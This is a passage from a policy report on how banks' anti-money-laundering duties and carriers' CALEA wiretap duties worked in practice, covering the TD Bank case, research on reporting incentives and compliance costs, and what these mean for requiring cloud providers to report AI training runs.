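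Some employees did raise concerns about the network. Branch staff sent repeated referrals until a manager in the investigations unit told them to stop for six months because the unit was already looking into it. Some of the staff took this to mean that the bank had approved the activity. One TD manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL," in an email that Fortune quotes.

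The head of US compliance also received regular lists of the customers who handled the most cash. In 2020 the lists included a supposed clothing company that moved between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, partly during the pandemic, when many cash businesses had little trade. An analyst had singled the company out. The compliance head's only comment was to ask for the list quarterly instead of monthly.

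TD eventually filed SARs on more than 70 percent of the network's transactions by value, though many were late. Only six of the SARs named Sze as a subject, and those six covered less than a tenth of his illicit activity. An official who only counted TD's reports on these accounts could have thought the bank was doing its job.

In a separate scheme, a branch employee opened more than 2,000 accounts, many for shell companies, and took bribes for some of them. Criminals used dozens of debit cards to withdraw drug money from cash machines in Colombia. TD took an average of five months to file SARs on five of these accounts, and the reports left out the employee's part in the scheme.

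### How banks can report too much and too little

The same incentives can produce both defensive filing and its apparent opposite, TD's neglect. An alert leaves a record that an examiner can find, so filing a report is the cautious choice.

A missing rule leaves no such record. Adding a rule means paying for software and then for analysts every year, while the penalty for leaving it out may come a decade later or never. The OCC examined TD regularly, yet the ACH gap lasted more than ten years. By the time regulators act, the managers who saved the money may have moved to other jobs.

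In Takáts's model, banks stop monitoring when they expect low fines and report everything when they expect high ones. Real banks can expect a heavy penalty for ignoring an alert and, at the same time, a light one for never generating it. Strict scrutiny of alerts may even discourage monitoring, since each new alert then brings more paperwork and legal risk.

TD's performance measures probably made this worse. For years, it adjusted its monitoring rules mainly to reduce false alarms and raise the share of alerts that led to SARs. A bank can raise that share by switching off a rule whose alerts rarely lead to SARs, even if no other rule covers the same crime. In 2011 TD "paused" a rule on large cash deposits by businesses and left it off for at least a decade.

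A bank can also keep filing automatic reports without anyone thinking about what they contain. One travel agency handled far more cash than such a business should. TD filed nearly 2,000 CTRs covering more than $85 million of that cash, but no SARs on it.

A regulator could catch this kind of failure by asking which types of transaction the software covers and testing the answer with sample payments. TD wrongly recorded for years that its system covered ACH payments, because nobody checked. When the bank compared its old software with a replacement in 2023, the gap was obvious, and it estimated that it would need almost three times as many compliance staff. Executives saw at least four presentations on the gap over the following months, but the bank began to deal with it only after a regulator found out.

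### Profit pressure and criminal customers

A conflict of interest underlies the budget problem, because a bank earns money from the customers it is supposed to report. In 2021 TD took on a group of companies that claimed to trade in precious metals and soon began to deposit large amounts of cash. Another bank had closed the group's accounts within a month. TD's sales team acknowledged "the cash is what is making this [relationship] so lucrative". TD waived fees and arranged armoured cars, and it filed its first SAR more than a year later, after several subpoenas. A similar conflict could arise where cloud companies own stakes in the AI developers they would have to report.

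*Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, studies whether this conflict affects banks more generally. In their model, a bank has safe customers and risky ones, some of whom are criminals. For each risky customer, the bank receives a signal that either reveals whether the customer is a criminal or reveals nothing. A lax bank reports only the customers it knows to be criminals, while a strict bank also reports those it is unsure about.

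The authorities investigate every report and occasionally inspect an entire bank. They therefore catch every criminal who uses a strict bank. At a lax bank, a criminal's chance of getting caught is

s + (1 − s) × a

where s is the chance that the signal is informative and a is the chance of a full inspection. If s is 50 percent and a is 10 percent, the chance is 55 percent. Criminals can learn which banks are lax from the questions that staff ask, or from one another, and take their business there.

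The effect on the number of reports can be surprising. In the invented example below, half of all risky customers are criminals and the signal is informative half the time. The lax bank attracts four times as many risky customers:

| | Strict bank | Lax bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risky customers | 100 | 400 |
| Criminals among them | 50 | 200 |
| Reports filed | 75 | 100 |
| Criminals not reported | 0 | 100 |

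The lax bank files more reports than the strict one and still misses 100 criminals. If it attracted fewer than 300 risky customers, it would file fewer reports than the strict one. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

The model also explains why weak banks might choose to be lax. A large fine deters a struggling bank less than one with healthy ordinary profits, because the struggling bank cannot lose more than it has. It may therefore gamble on the extra business. Gao and colleagues show that pressure on managers to hit an earnings target can have the same effect.

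To test this, they used FinCEN's counts of laundering-related SARs from banks in about 3,000 counties between 2013 and 2019. SARs are secret, so the counts don't show which banks filed them. They estimated the condition of each county's banks by averaging the banks' finances, weighting each bank by its share of local deposits. They then compared changes in reporting between counties in the same state and year, which removes lasting differences between counties and anything that affected a whole state.

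Counties had more SARs where banks faced more competition, were less profitable or were more thinly capitalised. A one-standard-deviation rise in market concentration was associated with 11 to 16 percent fewer SARs. The link with profitability was smaller, at 2 to 4 percent depending on the measure.

Crime might explain the pattern if it both hurts banks and leads to more reports. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at the boom in shale oil and gas, which brought large deposits to banks with branches in the drilling regions. Some of those banks also had branches in distant counties with no shale. A typical rise in exposure to the boom was associated with roughly 4 to 10 percent fewer SARs in those counties. This is the study's best evidence that a bank's condition affects its reporting, because drilling in Texas or North Dakota should have little direct effect on crime elsewhere.

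Gao and colleagues used a statistical model that combined report counts, bank profits and laundering penalties to infer that weaker banks became laxer and did not simply file more reports. They estimated that the laxest tenth of banks handled about 30 percent more criminal customers than the strictest tenth.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether struggling banks might file more SARs because they couldn't afford good software or because they feared fines. But the link with profitability was concentrated among the ten largest banks, which can best afford software. Higher SAR counts also preceded more laundering penalties, and Gao and colleagues argue that purely defensive reports should not predict real violations.

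That last argument is weaker than it looks. A bank under investigation may start filing more reports long before the public hears of a penalty. TD nearly doubled its compliance staff in the six months to May 2024, before it pleaded guilty. The county data also cannot show that lax banks filed the extra reports, since a stricter competitor nearby might have filed them after noticing more criminals in the area. And nobody observed the laundering, so the accuracy of the estimates of criminal customers depends on the model's assumptions.

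TD fits the theory only in part, because it was profitable, with net income of about $2.3 billion in 2023, and the pressure came from a cost target. But both the case and the study show why a regulator should not treat a high number of reports as a sign of vigilance. The number means little unless the regulator also knows how much business the bank monitored and how many criminals it attracted.

### Whether large penalties solve the problem

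Large fines are the usual answer to this incentive, but they make neglect unprofitable only if they are likely enough. Suppose a bank saves $250 million a year on compliance for ten years and then pays a $3 billion fine. It loses $500 million overall, so a bank that foresaw the fine would have obeyed the law. But if the chance of a fine is below about 83 percent, neglect is profitable on average. Managers who expect to leave within five years need an even bigger deterrent, unless the penalty can apply to them too.

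There is some evidence that penalties work. Filings rose after the large fines of 2004 and 2005, and TD spent heavily on compliance once it knew it was under investigation. But both responses came after enforcement had become visible, and TD had failed to report before. In 2013 FinCEN penalised it for not reporting transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme, yet between 2018 and 2023 it processed more than $300 million for another one. It began reporting this activity only after law enforcement inquired in 2021, and at first reported about 1 percent of it.

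Repeat offences are common among large companies. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* identified 38 corporations that had received more than one leniency agreement from the Justice Department, half of them banks or other financial firms. Public Citizen campaigns for tougher enforcement, and its count covers all kinds of offence. *The Cost of Doing Business*, an academic study of public companies, found that repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. Large firms also have more employees who might break the law, so we should expect some repeat offences even if fines deter crime.

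*Do Banks Profit from Failing to Control Money Laundering?* (Ferwerda and Zwiers, 2022) compares banks' profits and deposit growth in years with and without a penalty, using 713 penalties worth $227 billion against 36 international banks between 2006 and 2019. Fines for a bank's own misconduct, such as rigging interest rates, generally hurt its performance, but fines for failing to stop customers' misconduct did not. Banks generally did better after fines for weak controls on money laundering.

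Perhaps banks do better after such a fine because it advertises them to launderers, or convinces investors that they put profit first. The data do not show whether either explanation is right, and banks may do better for unrelated reasons. The study also measured finances, not later compliance. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that shame and lost customers add much to the punishment beyond the fine itself.

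Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the wider evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) and concluded that major banks have repeatedly failed to meet their obligations and that regulators have supervised them inadequately. They found no evidence that laundering is declining, though they accept that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Enforcement has also become less predictable. Fines for laundering and sanctions failures fell 61 percent in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Money Laundering and Sanction Fines Fall 61% Amid US Deregulation*, although the TD case had inflated the previous year's total.

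The TD settlement included two remedies besides fines. BankersOnline reported that FinCEN required an independent monitor for four years, so the full term cannot end before late 2028. The OCC capped the assets of TD's US banks and can lower the cap if they fail to fix their controls. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a law-firm publication, suggested that the cap might eventually hurt TD more than the fines. A cap is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense because its cost grows the longer the banks take to fix their controls.

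Prosecutors have meanwhile pursued employees. In July 2026 two former mid-level employees received prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). By October a former Florida branch employee had admitted laundering about $4.8 million in return for small bribes (Appel, 2026, *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*). These cases may deter bribery in the branches, but they do little to change the incentives of executives who set compliance budgets.

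The bank has recovered well. In August 2026 it reported fast-growing US profits and repeated its plan to open 100 new American branches (Place, 2026, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*). In December, BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported that the bank was still repairing its anti-money-laundering controls and was increasingly focused on managing its costs.

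## What anti-money-laundering duties did to small banks and unwanted customers

TD Bank survived its penalties, but First Bank of Delaware, a much smaller bank, lost its charter in November 2012 over failures in its money-laundering controls (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, *The Weight of Compliance*, 2026). Few small banks lose their charters this way, but compliance costs may still shift business to larger banks and lead banks to turn away customers who are expensive to check.

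### Costs by size of bank

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) has the most detailed figures and itemizes the 2018 costs of 11 banks and credit unions. Complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and about 0.6 percent at the three largest. Total compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at a bank with more than $50 billion in assets.

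Part of the gap comes from manual work. In 2018 FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of suspects to look for among their customers. One small credit union looked up each name by hand, which took about eight hours per list and made up nearly a third of its compliance costs. Most of the others had software that did it in an hour or less.

Other costs arise however small the bank is. Nine of the 11 paid an outside auditor to test their controls, for about $14,000 on average, and one small community bank paid about $7,200 a year for basic monitoring software. To see how such costs affect banks of different sizes, suppose that every bank must spend $40,000 a year on an audit, software and part of an employee's time. Suppose it also spends 0.5 percent of its operating expenses on checks that grow with its business. These numbers are invented:

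| Operating expenses | Fixed cost | Cost that grows with the bank | Total as a share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $40,000 | $15,000 | 1.8% |
| $30 million | $40,000 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| $3 billion | $40,000 | $15 million | 0.5% |

The smallest bank's share is more than three times the largest bank's, which is close to what GAO found. But a bank ten times the size of the smallest avoids most of this disadvantage. Fixed costs of this kind burden very small firms but give very large firms little advantage over medium-sized ones.

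GAO chose the 11 banks to differ in size, location and other respects, so they do not represent the whole industry. Surveys cover many more banks in less detail. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, asks several hundred community banks each year what share of their spending goes to complying with regulations of all kinds. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, by CSBS's chief economist (Siems 2025), compares the smallest quarter of these banks with the largest quarter from 2015 to 2024. The smallest banks spent 11 to 15.5 percent of their personnel costs on compliance, and the largest spent 5.6 to 9.6 percent. Compliance's share of accounting and auditing costs was 5 to 17 percentage points higher at the smaller banks (ABA Banking Journal 2025). Only legal costs showed no consistent gap.

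Even the "largest" banks in this comparison are small by national standards, since that group started at $922 million in assets in 2024. The figures are bankers' own estimates, and a banker who wants lighter rules has a reason to guess high. But that would inflate the figures for banks of every size, so it wouldn't by itself explain why smaller banks report more.

Money-laundering rules account for only part of these costs. Among the 268 banks in the 2025 survey, they made up 24.9 percent of compliance spending, slightly less than rules on banks' financial soundness (CSBS 2025). If that share is the same for banks of every size, the smallest banks spend about 3 to 4 percent of their payroll on complying with money-laundering rules, and the largest in the survey spend about 1.4 to 2.4 percent.

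Some published figures are much higher. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimates that these rules cost small banks 0.83 percent of total assets and large banks 0.08 percent (quoted in Ağca et al.). A bank's operating expenses are usually around 3 percent of its assets, so if the estimate were right, small banks would be spending more than a quarter of their budgets on compliance, which is hard to believe given GAO's itemised figures.

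### Whether enforcement moved business to large banks

Small banks may pay more and still keep their customers, so Ağca and colleagues studied whether they lost business after US enforcement became tougher in 2012. That year FinCEN set up a separate enforcement division, and regulators began requiring firms to admit wrongdoing when they settled. In December HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering. About half of enforcement actions between 2002 and 2011 included a monetary penalty, compared with about 90 percent between 2012 and 2015.

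The tougher policy applied nationwide, but it should have cost banks more in places with more dirty money. By 2012, the White House drug policy office had designated about one county in six as a High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area. Ağca and colleagues compared changes in banking in those counties with changes elsewhere between 2010 and 2016, and checked whether large and small banks fared differently. They counted a bank as large if it was in the top 1 percent by deposits and had at least 100 branches. Because many banks operate in several counties, they could also compare the same bank's business in designated and other counties in the same year. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole bank, such as a bad year for its loans.

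After 2012, relative to other counties, small banks lost branches and deposits in the drug-trafficking counties, while large banks gained both. The total number of branches followed the same path in both groups of counties. For small banks' branches, this relative decline was only a few percent. The estimates for deposits look much larger, but they rely on a transformation that is hard to interpret when many observations are zero, as they are here. Ağca and colleagues got similar results from a measure designed for firms that enter and leave markets, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

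As small banks retreated, large banks replaced their lending in the drug-trafficking counties, and total lending there did not fall relative to elsewhere. Local firms could otherwise have been left short of credit, because small banks often lend based on their knowledge of the borrower. Large banks made 14 percent more small-business loans under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend to poorer people in the areas they serve. The number of business establishments rose by about 1 percent and median asking prices for homes by about 5 percent. Ağca and colleagues suggest that the large banks may have been better at lending than some of the banks they replaced.

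The drug-trafficking counties typically have about six times as many people as the others, and large banks might have expanded in populous places anyway. But large banks' share of branches had moved in parallel in the two groups until 2012. The results also broadly held when Ağca and colleagues matched each drug-trafficking county with a similar one, used only neighbouring counties for comparison or left out booming housing markets. However, Ağca and colleagues cannot show that compliance costs jumped when enforcement tightened, because their cost data begin in 2015. They also cannot tell how many small banks the policy closed nationwide, because it also applied in the counties they used for comparison.

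Another possible explanation is that large banks expanded because they feared prosecution less. SAR filings rose disproportionately in the drug-trafficking counties as large banks moved in. Better detection would produce that rise, but so would defensive filing or an influx of criminal customers, and the data cannot distinguish among these causes.

Lending was hurt more in Colombia than in the United States. In *Drug Money and Bank Lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) found that a money-laundering policy reduced deposits in areas with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that depended on those deposits lent less in other parts of the country, and investment, sales and employment fell at small firms that borrowed from them. The effect may have been milder in the United States because large banks were ready to step in.

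### Other reasons why banks disappeared

The number of commercial banks in the United States fell 27 percent between 2015 and 2024, from 5,338 to 3,914, according to the counts in Siems's paper. But consolidation began long before the large money-laundering fines. Thousands of banks disappeared between the mid-1980s and 2000, as states lifted their limits on branches and out-of-state owners. In 1994 Congress let banks open branches across state lines, so a company that had needed a separate bank in each state could merge them into one.

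Technology and low interest rates also put pressure on small banks. Online banking and expensive computer systems favour banks that can spread the cost over many customers. Years of near-zero interest rates after 2008 narrowed the gap between what banks earn on loans and what they pay on deposits, which is the main source of income for most small banks.

Other regulation probably affected small banks more than the money-laundering rules. Siems cites research by Cyree on banking companies with less than $5 billion in assets between 1991 and 2014, which found modest cost increases after the PATRIOT Act and a heavier burden after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis. After Dodd-Frank, small banks hired more staff and made fewer loans per employee.

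Bankers rank regulation below several other worries. In the CSBS survey for 2025, 88 percent rated interest margins an extremely or very important external risk, compared with 75 percent for regulation. Margins and deposit growth topped the list again in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026). Banks that had seriously considered selling themselves most often cited a lack of economies of scale, which 61 percent of them called extremely or very important. That answer partly reflects compliance costs.

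Anti-money-laundering duties therefore look like a secondary cause of consolidation. They account for about a quarter of community banks' compliance costs, and the best American study finds a change of only a few percent in small banks' branches, even in the counties where the duties should hurt most. They probably hastened some mergers that other pressures had already made likely. Some concentration may improve compliance, if Gao and colleagues are right that competition encourages banks to be lax.

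### Why banks refuse whole groups of customers

De-risking includes limiting a customer's services as well as closing accounts. Suppose that a money transmitter, a firm that sends customers' money to people elsewhere, pays a bank $5,000 a year in fees. Monitoring the account costs the bank $4,000 a year. The bank also estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the account will lead to a $3 million penalty, an expected cost of $3,000. Keeping the account would lose the bank an average of $2,000 a year, so it does better to close it.

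A bank could investigate each money transmitter and keep the safest ones as customers. But the fees from transmitters leave little to pay for investigations, so it is often cheaper to refuse them all. The bank doesn't count the harm to migrants who can no longer send money home, or any loss to the police if the money moves to a channel where nobody files reports.

The numbers in this example are invented, but bankers describe the same reasoning. At least six of the 11 banks in GAO's cost study refused accounts to money services businesses. A representative of one said such accounts did not bring in enough to cover the cost of monitoring them unless the bank charged higher fees. Another small bank decided not to open a branch near a college because of the risk and cost of monitoring the college's many international students.

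Account closures were common in the years after the HSBC settlement. In a GAO survey, 40 of 86 banks with money transmitter customers had closed at least one transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Some closures were probably justified, since banks often said that the customer had not provided information they needed for their checks. Other banks said that compliance costs had made the customer unprofitable or that these accounts attracted attention from regulators. The 40 banks include any that closed only one of many transmitter accounts, so the figure does not show how many transmitters lost banking services.

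Banks on the south-west border handle a lot of cash and many cross-border payments, so they have to monitor even honest customers more closely, according to a GAO study. An estimated 80 percent of banks there (plus or minus 11 percentage points) limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk because those customers drew extra regulatory attention, according to RegReport (2018), a compliance news service. The border counties had also been losing bank branches since 2012, but GAO judged money-laundering risk to be a relatively minor factor. This fits the finding by Ağca and colleagues that enforcement changed who owned the branches more than how many there were.

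Banks also stop serving other banks. A bank in a small country usually can't make dollar payments directly, so it keeps an account with a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent, which makes them for it. The correspondent has to worry about the smaller bank's customers, whom it has never met, and it may earn little from a small country's payments. Research at the Bank for International Settlements, using records from the payment-messaging network Swift, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. The decline was largest in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

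We would expect that pattern if fear of penalties drove the withdrawal, but banks were also cutting unprofitable business after the financial crisis, and sanctions made some countries harder to serve. Losing these banking links can make it slower and more expensive for people to receive money from relatives abroad. *Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* warns that policies against financial crime can hold back growth and access to banking in poor countries.

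Researchers know much less about where the dropped customers went. Some found an institution that specialized in serving them. One credit union in GAO's cost study, with between $101 million and $200 million in assets, served money services businesses and charged them a monthly fee to help pay for extra work such as site visits. It filed 17,691 cash reports in 2018, while a credit union of similar size filed 42. Customers whom most banks refuse can therefore end up with a few small institutions, and many would lose their banking at once if one of these stopped serving them.

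Other customers may have switched to cash. Ağca and colleagues looked for signs that dirty money had moved from banks into cash-heavy businesses such as bars and restaurants, but found that these businesses shrank in the drug-trafficking counties after 2012. The money could still have moved into informal money transfers, which leave few traces in business statistics.

### Attempts to lighten the burden

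The Bank Secrecy Act generally covers small banks, but each bank's compliance programme has to match its risks, so a credit union with a few hundred local members can have a much simpler programme than an international bank. Regulators usually examine each bank every 12 to 18 months. GAO found that they cited about 23 percent of banks a year for violations between fiscal years 2015 and 2018, but most violations were technical, such as an occasional late report. Examiners found serious weaknesses in a bank's compliance programme in about 1.4 percent of examinations, and less than 1 percent led to formal enforcement. This approach has spared most banks severe punishment, but the smallest banks in GAO's study still spent a larger share of their budgets on compliance.

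Some exemptions take more work to use than they save. A bank can stop filing cash reports on certain business customers if it submits a form to FinCEN and reviews their eligibility every year. The credit union with 17,691 reports decided this would take too much time for its money services customers, and each report cost it only about $3. Four of the 11 banks used no exemptions.

Raising the reporting thresholds would also cut costs by less than it cuts reports. GAO cites a FinCEN estimate that doubling the cash threshold to $20,000 would have reduced banks' cash reports by about 65 percent in 2018. But these reports made up only about 3 percent of compliance costs on average in GAO's study, so even if their cost also fell by 65 percent, total costs would fall by only about 2 percent. Doubling the threshold for suspicious activity reports (SARs) to $10,000 would have reduced banks' SARs by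 21 percent. But completing and filing SARs accounted for only about 7 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting. Most of the cost came from monitoring accounts and investigating alerts, much of which banks would still have to do under a higher threshold.

Sharing resources addresses fixed costs more directly. In October 2018 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators confirmed that small banks could pool resources for tasks such as staff training and independent testing. Banks can also share services through a common owner. River Run Bancorp in Massachusetts owns three community banks with about $3.7 billion in combined assets and runs their accounting, technology and training centrally. Its chief executive told CSBS that this lets the group hire staff and buy technology on the scale of a larger bank. But the group formed through mergers, so it lowered costs by reducing the number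 of independent owners. Competing banks could avoid this by sharing resources without merging, though there is little evidence on how many have tried it.

In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify the people who own or control a business customer each time that customer opens an account, according to the Wisconsin Bankers Association's *February 2026 Compliance Journal* (2026). Banks must still watch for suspicious transactions and update customer information when the risk warrants it. The change will probably save large banks the most staff time. In 2018 the largest bank in GAO's study opened more than 36,000 accounts for companies and other legal entities, while one small credit union opened only one.

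In 2019 GAO recommended that regulators improve how examiners judge banks' controls on money transmitter accounts, for example through training. A bank has less reason to refuse these customers if examiners can recognise adequate controls. In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on account closures that concentrated instead on political motives. He told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned people away because of their politics, their religion or a lawful business that the bank disfavoured for political reasons. The order doesn't change the cost of monitoring, so a bank still has a commercial reason to drop a money transmitter when monitoring costs more than the account brings in fees.

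Earlier relief did not remove small banks' disadvantage. In 2024, the gap in compliance spending between the smallest and largest community banks was still statistically significant. It is too soon to measure the effect of the latest changes, including FinCEN's proposal to punish only serious failures in well-designed programmes, but bankers have already become somewhat less hopeful. In the second-quarter sentiment survey that CSBS (2026) published in July, the measure of expected regulatory burden had worsened again, and the association said conditions might not be easing as much as the previous survey had indicated.

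## The 1994 US wiretap law and its costs for carriers

A telephone carrier under CALEA files no reports on its customers, so unlike a bank, it has no reason to file defensively. But it faces fixed costs, and the government has to find out whether interception equipment that may go unused for years would work.

### Why digital switching worried the FBI

Police could once tap a telephone by attaching wires to terminal posts on the suspect's line. By the early 1990s this often failed, because a tap on the original line missed calls forwarded to another number, and mobile phones had no line to tap. Police increasingly needed access to the switch, the specialised computer that connects calls, and only the carrier could provide it.

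In March 1994 the FBI's director told Congress of 91 cases in which technology had kept agencies from fully carrying out court orders for surveillance. A month later the FBI had found 183, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In 54 of them, the mobile network could not run enough wiretaps at once. Others involved speed dialling, voicemail and call forwarding. The FBI compiled this list while asking for a new law, and the list doesn't show what share of all wiretaps failed.

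Carriers already had to help with authorised wiretaps under a 1968 statute and its amendments, but it was unsettled whether they also had to design their networks to make wiretaps possible. In October 1994 Congress passed CALEA, which required them to do so and gave them four years to comply.

### What a carrier must be able to do

The main duties are in *Assistance capability requirements*, a section of the U.S. Code. When an agency has a court order or other lawful authorisation, the carrier must be able to separate one customer's communications from everyone else's and let the agency intercept them. It must do the same for "call-identifying information", which shows where each call came from and went to, if it is reasonably available. It must deliver both in a form that the agency can send to its own offices. It must do all this without alerting the customer or exposing other people's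 calls.

Under the law, agencies cannot require a particular network design or stop a carrier from offering a new service. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

Suppose a detective gets a court order to listen to a suspect's mobile phone. She sends the order to the carrier's surveillance staff, who enter the suspect's number into a system at a central office. Software on the switches then copies the suspect's calls and the data about them. The carrier sends the copy over a phone line, a secure internet connection or a dedicated circuit to the agency's "wireroom", where computers decode and record it.

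Before CALEA, both the carrier's staff and the police had to be at the switch, and data could take weeks to arrive. Officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they could now often get it within a day. But a wiretap with the new features cost an agency about $2,200 in carrier fees, compared with about $250 for a traditional one. Of 82 agencies that said they carried out electronic surveillance, 31 said that carriers' fees limited how many wiretaps they ran. Two carriers told one California agency that they complied with CALEA, but the agency would have had to pay about $292,500 to install lines to all of their switches, so it used traditional wiretaps instead.

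### Who decided the technical details

CALEA left the technical details to industry standards bodies, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Anyone who thinks a standard is inadequate can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to set further requirements.

The industry published its first standard in December 1997. The Justice Department objected that the standard lacked nine features, such as access to conference calls that a suspect had set up and to digits dialled after a call connected. In 1999 the FCC required six of the nine. The industry challenged the decision in court, and in 2000 the court sent four of the six back to the FCC. In April 2002 the FCC again required all six. According to Qwest, a carrier that was asking for more time, the original standard already provided about 95 percent of what the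 law required. The dispute over the rest took four years, and the auditors considered it the main reason for CALEA's delays.

The FBI complained that it had one vote in standards groups dominated by industry, and that it had to explain why it needed each feature, when it would have preferred carriers to explain why a feature was not feasible. Carriers replied that the FBI was slow to define its needs and opposed any standard that did not include all of them. Both complaints are plausible. Letting industry write the standard kept the police from designing telephone networks, but it also gave the companies that would bear much of the cost a chance to delay.

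### Who paid

Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. The sum was a compromise between widely differing guesses, generally made without a formal engineering analysis. Carriers generally had to cover the cost of making newer equipment compliant. Older equipment counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for the changes or the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it, so carriers had good reason to wait for reimbursement before modifying it.

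The FBI spent $451.7 million, about 90 percent of the fund, on software licences from equipment manufacturers, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's audit *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). Buying in bulk brought the price well below the manufacturers' first offers. But the manufacturers would not disclose their costs, so the auditors could not tell whether the price was reasonable.

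The licences did not cover activating the software or training staff to use it. Only about $7.5 million went to carriers for activation and testing, and in 2007 Congress took back $40.3 million. One carrier had asked for $170 million, far more than the fund had left.

Carriers' estimates of their costs vary widely. Two mobile carriers told auditors that they had spent about $14 million and $40 million. Two landline carriers reported about $24,000 and $33,000 per switch, while the FBI agreed to pay two others about $2,500 per switch. The FBI had already bought the software by then, which probably explains part of the gap. The carriers' figures were also unaudited, and a carrier that hopes for reimbursement has a reason to estimate high.

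### Whether the equipment was ready

By 2006 the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10 to 20 percent of landline switches. Its estimates for mobile switches were about 50 percent for those from before 1995 and 90 percent for newer ones. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General could not vouch for these numbers, because carriers did not have to report whether they complied and the FCC did not have a complete list of carriers. The FBI had assumed that carriers that stopped asking for more time were now compliant. Similarly, TD Bank's missing monitoring rules went unnoticed because nobody had to test the bank's claims about what it covered.

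In December 2005 the FBI sent carriers a voluntary survey, and 258 of them answered. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that nearly 40 percent of their switches could not produce a compliant wiretap. Its figures break down as follows:

| Condition of the switch | Switches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software not installed | 169 | 4% |
| Software installed but not activated | 151 | 4% |
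| Software active, but staff not trained to use it | 1,210 | 31% |
| Ready | 2,328 | 60% |

Most of the switches that were not ready had working software but nobody trained to use it. A regulator that checked only whether carriers had installed the software would have counted 96 percent of the switches as ready. The survey covered only about a fifth of the country's switches, and carriers that had done little may have been less likely to answer.

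The FBI also tested the systems of companies that were willing to cooperate. The auditors reviewed 50 defects from these tests, 26 of which led to incomplete data. One system could not begin an interception until the suspect's computer and modem were on. The tests show that a system can appear to comply and still fail, but because the companies volunteered, the results cannot be used to estimate how common such failures were.

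Enforcement was weak. About 1,400 carriers applied for two-year extensions in 2000, 607 in 2002 and about 400 in 2004. The FBI supported most of these requests if the carrier gave it a schedule and did not delay work in the areas where police used the most wiretaps. By 2006 the FBI had never asked a court to enforce the law, although courts could impose fines of up to $10,000 a day. An industry representative said this proved that no carrier's failure had made the police lose important evidence. But local police said they did not bother to get a court order for a wiretap they knew the carrier could not carry out.

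The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed wiretaps. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service on mobile phones, and none involved a landline. By then 88 percent of authorised wiretaps were on portable devices. But the FBI planned to spend the rest of its fund on old landline switches, and the auditors told it to reconsider.

### The extension to the internet

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband and internet telephony. CALEA lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if treating it as a carrier is in the public interest.

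Opponents took this to mean that a service had to be in widespread use before CALEA could apply. The FCC rejected that reading in its 2005 rule, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services*, and decided that a service qualifies if it replaces a significant part of what an individual customer used to get from a telephone line. In 1994 people used their telephone lines to dial up the internet as well as to talk, so broadband qualified. So did internet telephony that can both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them.

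A harder objection was that CALEA exempts "information services", and the FCC had classified broadband as one under another statute. The FCC answered that the two statutes have different structures, and that CALEA's clause on replacement services would have little effect if the exemption covered all such services. Telecom companies, nonprofits and educators challenged the rule in court over its cost and its effect on privacy. In June 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The newly covered companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, and Bradner (2007) pointed out that this time the government provided no money.

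### What the exemption means for the cloud

*Interception of Digital and Other Communications*, a chapter of the U.S. Code, defines information services as those that let customers create, store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications link, including services that keep customers' files for them. The exemption applies to a company only "insofar as" it provides such a service, so one company can be exempt for part of its business and covered for the rest. A 1994 congressional report explained that sending an email is covered but storing it is not. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2006) confirmed that an internet provider has no CALEA duties for web hosting or storing email.

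CALEA almost certainly doesn't cover a cloud provider's business of renting out chips to train AI models, because the provider is selling storage and processing. If the same company sells internet telephony that connects to ordinary phone numbers, it has to comply for those calls. The FCC extended the law to broadband, but it would struggle to do the same for AI training, because training a model doesn't replace anything people did with a telephone line.

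Even if CALEA applied, it would be a poor tool for overseeing AI. It would let an agency with a lawful order copy a customer's communications, but it would not require the provider to report that a large training run was under way. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require that.

### Small carriers and the companies that comply for them

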